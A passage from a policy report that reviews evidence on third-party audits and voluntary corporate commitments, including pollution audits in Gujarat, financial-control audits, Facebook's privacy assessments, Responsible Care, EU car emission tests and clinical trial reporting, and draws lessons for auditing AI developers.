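About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the change in air pollution in the trial was not statistically significant.

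The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed either, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

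### Why the same auditors reported differently

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them, so the improvement cannot have come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is a reason to doubt that licensing AI auditors would be enough, though it might keep out incompetent ones.

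The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers had not randomised the bonuses separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their auditors.

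Inspecting plants more often had much less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion trial in which doubling the rate of government inspections raised compliance only slightly. According to the working paper version, the regulator cited the plants with extra inspections more than twice as often but was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties. The researchers had assigned the extra inspections at random, which they suspect was poor targeting. An outside body may therefore do well to assign auditors at random but let investigators decide where to look for serious violations.

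Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, with the plants paying the fees. But 3ie, which supported the trial, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced repeat measurements on site. Officials scrutinised the auditors' reports instead. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The trial's results therefore may not apply to the system Gujarat adopted. The trial also tested the full package for only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might start to collude over a longer period.

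### What audits of financial controls achieve

The evidence on Section 404(b), which requires an outside auditor's opinion on larger listed companies' financial controls, is much more mixed.

The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption. Accounting Today's *Small companies avoid internal controls attestations by taking on debt* describes a study which found that companies borrowed more to stay exempt. The exemption depends on the value of a company's publicly held shares, so raising money through debt instead of new shares can keep a company below the threshold.

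Companies exempt from the audit do not consistently have less reliable accounts. GAO cites SEC figures for 2014–2016 on the share of companies that had to correct a material error in their accounts each year. The rate was 2.5% among the smallest listed companies, which were exempt, 2.7% among the next size up, which had to have the audit, and 4% among newly listed companies with a temporary exemption. These groups differ in size and age, and an error at an exempt company may be less likely to be discovered, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the audit.

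Auditors also miss many problems. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Only 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors had given the other 66% a favourable opinion, then revised it after the problem became public. An error does not always mean that the controls were bad, but investors gain little from a warning issued once the problem is public.

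Two studies of the exemptions reach different conclusions. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (2017), Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that companies lost $719 million in operating performance by leaving bad controls unrepaired, and that share values fell by $935 million later than they would have if companies had disclosed the problem. These estimates depend on working out which companies had weaknesses they did not report. The fall in share values would have happened anyway, but the delay hurt people who bought shares in the meantime.

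In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues used a better design for isolating cause and effect. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the audit. The researchers compared changes in reporting at companies below that line and companies just above it. They found no evidence that reporting got worse at the exempt companies, few of which chose to keep paying for the audit. This is fairly good evidence that companies of this size can lose the requirement without an early decline in reporting. It does not show that the audit was useless when it began, because these companies may have kept the controls they had built for it.

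There is stronger evidence that inspecting auditors makes investors trust company accounts more. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on how many listed clients they have. Its inspections began at different times for different companies, so researchers could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once oversight began (an earlier version, *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found the same). Comparing the two groups supports the view that oversight caused the change, because a general change in the markets would have affected both. But the study measured how much investors trusted the accounts, and they could in principle have become more confident than the accounts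 deserved.

The PCAOB is still tightening its rules for auditors. A new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). But in May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring far fewer companies to have their controls audited. Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) explains that only companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and 60 months of reporting would need the audit. About 27% of listed companies would become exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) objected that Congress had meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make the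 lighter rules the default for about 81% of companies.

If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, newly listed Anthropic would not need an auditor's opinion on even its financial controls until late 2031.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook required an outside assessment of the company's privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose and paid the accountancy firm PwC to do this, and the Daily Herald reports that the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that in a sense the country had "been trying to do it on the cheap".

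PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for 2015 to 2017 and found that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). By then, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of 87 million users, as EPIC (2018) pointed out when it published a redacted copy of the assessment. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the data collection to 2014–2016, within periods that PwC was supposed to assess.

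Under the order, PwC had to give an opinion on Facebook's controls, but did not have to trace what outside app developers had done with users' data. That accounts for only part of the failure. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had taken inadequate steps against apps it knew were breaking its rules, which would be a weakness in the controls PwC was assessing.

PwC reached a very different conclusion after the scandal. In June 2019, it told Facebook that it could not complete its latest assessment but would have found that the privacy controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The FTC was investigating Facebook at the time. As in Gujarat, the same auditor reported differently when its work was more likely to face scrutiny, but one case without a comparison group can't establish why. PwC may have had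 better evidence by then, or may have become more willing to criticise its client.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new twenty-year order, which the law firm Kelley Drye called the FTC's most prescriptive privacy agreement ever. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and the FTC proposed further restrictions. Facebook's parent company, Meta, disputed the allegations and challenged the FTC in court.

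Facebook still paid for the assessment that found these gaps. Assessors can therefore report problems at a company that pays them, at least when a regulator can remove the assessor and is already watching the company closely. The assessments do not show whether users' data became any safer.

### The Ali Enterprises certificate

In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped many of the victims inside.

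The standard covers health and safety as well as subjects such as child labour and working hours. A local firm inspected the factory on RINA's behalf, and the factory was the paying client. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths.

Barred windows are easy to see, so technical difficulty is not a plausible excuse for missing them. The factory could have unlocked its doors for the inspectors, which is a good reason for unannounced visits, but it could not have hidden every fault in the building so easily. The workers had the most to lose from a false certificate, but they had no say in who inspected the factory. The Bangladesh Accord later gave trade unions a role in factory inspections. There are similar doubts about the stability certificates that Vale held for its dams.

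### The EU's audits of online platforms

The closest current precedent for auditing AI companies is the European Union's Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. They must also check whether it has kept any commitments it made under the act's voluntary codes of conduct.

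Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years, and bars firms that have recently sold the platform related services. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. It can remove confidential material from the published report but must send the European Commission the full version.

An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. One negative finding makes the overall opinion negative, so the findings on each duty are much more informative than the overall opinion. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found platforms in breach of some duties, such as those on public archives of advertisements. This suggests that auditors chosen and paid by a company will report at least some breaches when the law requires a verdict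 on each duty. Without repeat audits like those in Gujarat, nobody can tell how many breaches the auditors missed or left out.

Many of the duties are also vague. The act does not specify how well a platform must reduce a risk to public debate, for example, and auditors have to work partly from the benchmarks that platforms use to measure their own compliance.

After a critical report, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the act. Its first fine was €120 million, against X in December 2025, partly over X's advertising archive. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can't have prompted it. No fine appears to have started with an audit finding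 yet. Nobody has compared similar platforms with and without audits, so there is no good estimate of the audits' effect on users.

### How far AI companies meet the conditions

The table compares the arrangements in these cases.

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Who paid | Who checked the auditor's work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
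| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Colleges repeated 20% of readings | False reports fell by about 80%, and pollution fell |
| Section 404(b) | The company's audit committee | The company | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | Mixed evidence on accuracy |
| Facebook under the 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | The FTC received the reports | A favourable opinion despite the data leak |
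| Ali Enterprises | The factory | The factory | Nobody effectively | A certificate three weeks before the fire |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The Commission receives the full reports | Auditors report breaches, with unclear effects |

Only the trial measured the effect of changing the auditors' incentives, so the other rows cannot show which condition matters most. But they are consistent with the trial's main result, that auditors are more reliable when the company cannot choose them and someone else may repeat their work.

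AI companies are still far from the arrangement in the trial. They choose their own auditors under the White House accord, and even METR, which takes no fee, works at Anthropic's invitation. Developers could instead pay into a central fund, and an outside body could choose the auditors. But very few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, so random assignment might often select the same ones. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, and a fixed term of several years would also stop a company from dismissing an auditor over one bad report.

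Some claims would be easy to check again. A second team could run the same test on the same saved version of a model and compare the scores, or search the access logs for an untested model without announcing which month it would examine. Developers would have to keep the old versions and the logs. Auditors could also be paid for accuracy on claims like these.

Checking one auditor's result against another's would work much less well for a company's opinion that its model poses a low risk. The auditors in Gujarat measured pollutants against numerical limits, so a second reading could expose a false one. Two honest evaluators could disagree about a model's risk, and a bonus for matching the second might only teach the first to guess what the second would say. Publishing both assessments and their reasons would be more useful.

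Finally, someone has to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants most likely to face that penalty were the ones that reduced their pollution. The European Commission and California can penalise AI developers, but the White House accord lets the company's own board decide how to respond to a critical audit.

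## What happened in sectors that relied on voluntary promises?

Nobody can yet measure the long-term effects of AI companies' safety commitments, because the oldest are only about three years old. Chemical companies, large carbon emitters and professional investors have made voluntary promises for longer, and researchers have compared some of those promises with data. The promises usually made little measurable difference. The main exception is a voluntary programme for chemical companies, whose members seem to have had fewer accidents, at least in its early years.

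### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the following years showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could lose the public's trust because of a careless one. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care to improve its members' record and image. Every member had to adopt the programme.

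Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. When the study came out in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

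Outsiders could check what members achieved only because federal law made plants report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. Some belonged to the association before the programme existed, so they can't all have joined to hide their pollution. But the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out. Large, well-known companies were also especially likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

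Members also improved more slowly. After adjusting for size and other differences, King and Lenox found that, from 1990, the average yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. The industry as a whole cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise lower emissions while improving more slowly than its competitors. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

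The main objection is that members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, perhaps by having plants that were harder to clean up. When King and Lenox used a model that removes fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, though this test relied on the few companies that joined or left. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

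Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to address this objection. If regulators put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, Dow has to clean up that plant anyway, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for the whole company. The pressure does not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if Dow joins for this reason, the change in pollution at the Louisiana plant is a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

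The published version of their study (2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9%. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in several calculations. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution. The method assumes that Dow did not carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If Dow did, the programme would tend to look better than it was, so this is unlikely to explain the increase.

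King and Lenox suggest how membership could make a company less careful. If all members can point to the same codes, activists and regulators find it harder to single out the worst members, so companies face less pressure to spend money on cleaning up.

### Why accidents were different

The same programme had better results on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

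A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its own equipment and is hard to hide, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company therefore benefits from following other members' advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks, but following advice on reducing emissions may only cost it money.

The benefit may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

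AI developers have a similar mixture of motives. A developer that lets thieves copy its model's weights loses a valuable asset, so it has a selfish reason to keep a promise about security. It has less reason to keep a promise to prevent misuse if strangers would suffer most of the harm.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association decided to require its members to get certificates from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and certificates must be renewed every three years. King later wrote that the association had responded constructively to the research and that the changes seemed to have had a positive effect (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). But the study of environmental management that King cited came out in 2005, too early to measure the effect of compulsory certification.

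Later studies found no clear effect from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant difference on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. These results do not rule out a small benefit, and some members may have improved between 2002 and 2005 because they knew the auditors were coming.

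The certificates may have achieved little because a plant can have the required management system and still pollute heavily. BSI's *Chemical Responsible Care* explains that the programme's standard certificate verifies that a company has implemented this system. Certification may also have had little left to enforce. According to Quality Digest, regulation caught up with Responsible Care, so the share of the programme that went beyond the law fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

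The American Chemistry Council's own *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of injuries and illnesses had fallen by more than 26% since 2017 and that members were three times safer than the chemical industry overall. That is a good record, but the comparison does not account for differences in the size and type of plants. It also can't show whether the same companies would have been just as safe without Responsible Care.

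### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

A promise to cut emissions by a stated percentage by a stated year should be easier to check than a promise of "ongoing reduction". Lu (2025), in *Nature Climate Change*, examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, 320 (31%) stopped mentioning them, and 633 (about 61%) reported success.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was among the companies whose targets disappeared. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead (Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025)).

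The 88 companies that missed their targets seem to have faced almost no consequences. Only three received any media coverage for it. The researchers found no significant change in the companies' share prices, trading volume, environmental scores, tone of media coverage or shareholder proposals. They suggest that the public's lack of awareness may explain this. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that journalists mostly relied on what companies disclosed about their targets and seldom reported the outcomes independently. A company could therefore avoid bad publicity by not disclosing that it had missed its target.

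The figures have some weaknesses. A company that stopped mentioning its target may have met it or replaced it with a stricter one. The pandemic cut travel and industrial output in 2020, so some companies may have hit their targets by accident. And 88 failures are too few to rule out a small effect on share prices, especially if investors already expected the misses.

The study also has no comparison group of companies without targets, so it can't show whether targets reduced emissions or whether heavy polluters set them to look better. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, found little evidence that adopting a long-term net zero target led to large or immediate emissions cuts, though their estimates are consistent with gradual ones. Some of the more demanding management practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios, improved around the time companies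 adopted their targets. The Grantham Research Institute, in its summary of the paper, notes that such targets may formalise changes already under way.

The lack of consequences has not put companies off making promises, and may even have encouraged them. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

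The SEC could penalise fund managers for false claims about how they were already investing, but missing a target does not by itself make the original promise false. Under California's SB 53, a developer could still drop a difficult commitment before it is due, but would have to do so publicly. That would at least prevent the silence that protected many companies with climate targets.

### Investors who promised to be responsible

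The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a set of commitments backed by the United Nations, date from 2006. Pension funds, asset managers and other institutions that sign them promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. By the end of 2021 the signatories managed more than $120 trillion.

Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared the ESG scores of signatories' and non-signatories' portfolios. Outside the United States, signatories' portfolios scored better. American signatories' scores were at best similar to those of American non-signatories. American signatories also did not improve the scores of the companies they invested in, which weakens the defence that they had deliberately bought shares in low-scoring companies to reform them.

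American signatories scored worse than non-signatories if their recent investment returns had been poor, they served ordinary savers, or they joined late. This suggests that some of them signed to attract customers. An investment firm with poor returns needs another selling point, and ordinary savers are less able than large pension funds to check what a firm does with their money.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues attribute the American results to such commercial motives, a less developed market for ESG investing, and uncertainty about fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in clients' interests. An American manager might worry that rejecting a profitable company on ethical grounds would breach that duty. If so, even a sincere promise is unlikely to change much when managers think it conflicts with what the law requires.

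The comparison has two main limits. Rating agencies often disagree about how responsible a company is, so ESG scores are a rough measure of an investor's conduct. Signing also may not have caused the better portfolios outside the United States, because investors who already cared about ESG may have been the most likely to sign.

A breach would be hard to prove even with perfect scores. An investor can consider a company's pollution and still buy the shares, so a list of its holdings does not show whether it considered the pollution. The SEC had to look inside the asset manager DWS to discover how poorly the firm supervised its compliance with a similar promise.

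### The best case for self-regulation: nuclear power

American nuclear operators have a much stronger voluntary system. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which periodically sends teams to evaluate each plant. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, the operators gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change because they recognised that one operator's mistakes affect them all.

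INPO's reviewers know how a plant should run, so they can recognise problems that the public would miss. Membership alone does little for an operator's reputation, because its competitors are members too and the reviewers will inspect its plant. The industry's mutual insurer has also considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. INPO normally keeps its assessments private, but King and Lenox report that it had twice shown them to the NRC, which can carry out its own inspections. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

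In 2010, INPO's leaders told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Outside scholars have also credited INPO with reducing the risk of accidents. But there are no similar American plants outside the system to compare with its members. Even the industry's own account, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), credits the operators' safety culture and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any similar body for the oil industry would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

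AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are only a few leading developers, and a disaster at one would damage the others' reputations. Their staff would also be well qualified to review one another's safeguards.

But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose by letting other operators' experts inspect their work. AI developers compete intensely. Anthropic, which redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, would presumably not want OpenAI's engineers to inspect its work. Reviewers from an independent body could reduce that problem, but they would also need someone to turn to when a company ignored them. The NRC can shut down a reactor, but SB 53 gives no one comparable power over AI models.

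## Which mechanisms closed the gap in other sectors?

Four sectors have used mechanisms stronger than a voluntary promise. Europe replaced its fuel test for cars, the United States made companies publish medical trial results, clothing brands signed a binding contract on factory safety in Bangladesh, and whistleblowers and the American government took defence contractors to court for overstating their cybersecurity. The gap narrowed clearly in the Bangladeshi factories and in the fuel figures for ordinary European cars, though the cars themselves hardly improved. Nobody has published a good measurement of what happened after the defence contractor cases.

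### Cars in Europe

Every new car sold in the European Union has an official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions figure from a laboratory test. A carmaker whose average exceeds its EU target pays €95 per excess gram per kilometre for each car it registers. For a carmaker that misses its target and registers a million cars a year, lowering the official average by 10 grams per kilometre could save up to €950 million.

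Researchers measure the gap as the percentage by which cars' CO2 emissions on the road exceed the official figure. It grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016, according to *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), by researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). Carmakers had learned to do well in an outdated test. *Mind the Gap!*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, also blamed lax test procedures and pointed out that carmakers paid the organisations that ran the tests.

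The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and fully control these emissions only during the test. University researchers working with the ICCT noticed the discrepancy when they tested cars on the road. From 2017, Europe required new models to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides before going on sale, and later diesel cars emitted far less.

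Europe still tests cars' CO2 emissions in the laboratory, but the new test is longer and faster and takes account of optional equipment. The scandal can't have been the origin of this test, because the ICCT was already writing about plans for it in 2013, though the Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024) describes it as partly a reaction to the scandal.

| Cars | Official test | Source of road data | Gap |
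|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | Old | Drivers' fuel logs | 30% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | New | Drivers' fuel logs | 8% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2023 | New | Drivers' fuel logs | 12% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2021 | New | On-board monitors | 18% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2023 | New | On-board monitors | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | New | On-board monitors | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | New | On-board monitors | 401% |

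The drop from 30% to 8% is the best measure of the new test's effect, because both figures are for the same year and come from the same source, a German website where drivers record their fuel. The on-board monitors show a larger gap than the website, probably because they cover more company cars, so the difference between 8% and 18% does not mean that the gap more than doubled in three years. Both sources show the gap widening slightly between 2021 and 2023, and it seems to have levelled off in 2024, according to the website's data.

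The new test made the official figures more realistic, but it did not make the cars burn less fuel. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%.

Carmakers' early honesty may have been partly tactical. The EU set its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from carmakers' 2021 results, so companies had a reason to report high emissions at first. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* calculated that inflating the early results by 10 grams would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from the rules by 2025. Inflated results would also have made the gap look small at first, and some of the later widening may just be this effect wearing off. Loopholes in the test are a simpler explanation. Before the test began,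 Peter Mock of the ICCT predicted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2016) that it would roughly halve the gap but contained new loopholes that could widen it again.

Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers and national authorities collect the readings and report them to the European Commission, and the latest dataset covers 9.9 million vehicles, according to the European Environment Agency. In its first results, the Commission put the gap between official and real-life CO2 emissions at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars registered in 2021 (Agence Europe, *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*).

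The monitors also showed that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on average, against an official figure of 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The year before, the figures were 138 and 28. The official calculation assumes that owners drive mostly on electricity, but many seldom charge the battery. The EU plans to correct this assumption in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the correction.

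A carmaker pays no penalty for a wide gap, because its targets still depend only on the official figures. By the end of 2026, the Commission must assess whether it could adjust each company's performance for the gap, starting in 2030. US regulators have long had independent tests of cars already on the road, and CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes the ICCT's Uwe Tietge crediting those tests for a much smaller increase in the American gap. His explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two markets also have different cars and official tests.

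### Clinical trials

Companies and universities that test treatments have a reason to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. A 2007 American law requires them to post the results of many trials on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. A rule specifying which trials the law covers took effect in 2017, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018. The maximum fine rose from more than $10,000 a day to $14,724 by 2025, so a sponsor (the organisation responsible for a trial) could owe $5.4 million for a year's delay.

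For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre repeatedly downloaded the whole register and identified the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% at all. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors that fail to report, but it had not fined any, which the researchers suggest may explain the poor compliance.

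The unused fines can't be the whole explanation, because every sponsor faced them and some did much better than others. The odds that a company reported on time were about three times those of a university or other non-government sponsor. Sponsors with the most registered trials had odds almost twelve times those of sponsors with the fewest. A large drug company has staff to file these reports, while a professor who runs one trial may barely know the rule. The government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time.

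Compliance was much better where sponsors wanted the FDA to approve a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs and found that sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, and for all 41 that the law covered. Before the law, 10 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished in journals, compared with none of 6 afterwards. These numbers are small, and the earlier sponsors mostly had no duty to post anything. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the average delay in posting results exceeded the one-year limit for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

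The FDA's letters had a more striking effect. The agency first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA can publish a formal notice of noncompliance, and fines can follow after another 30 days. For *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) obtained the 57 pre-notices about missing results that the FDA had sent since 2013. More than 90% of the recipients had since reported their results, and those who reported after the letter took a median of about three weeks. All three sponsors that had received a formal notice by then complied within a month. One of them, an individual researcher, complied the day after the notice appeared, according to the University of California, San Francisco.

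It is unlikely that so many of the sponsors were about to report anyway, although there was no comparison group and the FDA may have written to those that were likely to respond. A letter takes the agency little effort, and the sponsor usually has the results already, so it is surprising that the FDA sent so few. At the start of 2021, almost 3,000 trials were missing results.

The FDA has since become somewhat more active. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA had also agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused a petition to impose fines. In October it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA has still never fined anyone,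 according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*.

In a much broader effort on 30 March 2026, the FDA sent automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results. TranspariMED, which had suggested the messages, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% and expects sponsors to post hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, one of the researchers who studied the pre-notices, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive." Nobody seems to have published a count of the responses yet.

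Either figure is better than the 36% missing in 2019, but the FDA's letters probably explain only part of the improvement. Sponsors of old trials have had more time to report late. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much university research, has also sent grant holders more than 300 letters about possible violations, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results* notes that the FDA did not disclose which years its percentage covers, which makes it hard to compare with earlier ones.

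### Garment factories in Bangladesh

Western clothing brands had promised safe working conditions in their codes of conduct long before April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited some of its factories, but they checked working conditions and not whether the building was structurally sound.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands began signing three weeks later, was a contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, along with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. Engineers working under an independent chief inspector examined each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards and published their findings, with a repair plan and deadlines. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it. The brands did not have to pay the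 whole repair bill, but they had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the work, through better prices, loans or direct payments, because a factory owner on a thin margin might be unable to pay for a new staircase.

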